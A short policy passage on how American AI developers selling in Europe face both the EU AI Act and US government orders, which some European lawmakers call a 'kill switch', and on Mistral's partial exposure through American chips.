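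Most frontier developers can't choose between the EU and US systems. An American company that sells in Europe has to follow the AI Act and is also subject to US government orders, which can cut off its European customers. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and cited it as an argument for European AI. Mistral is less exposed because it is French and trains its own models, but it still runs them on American chips.
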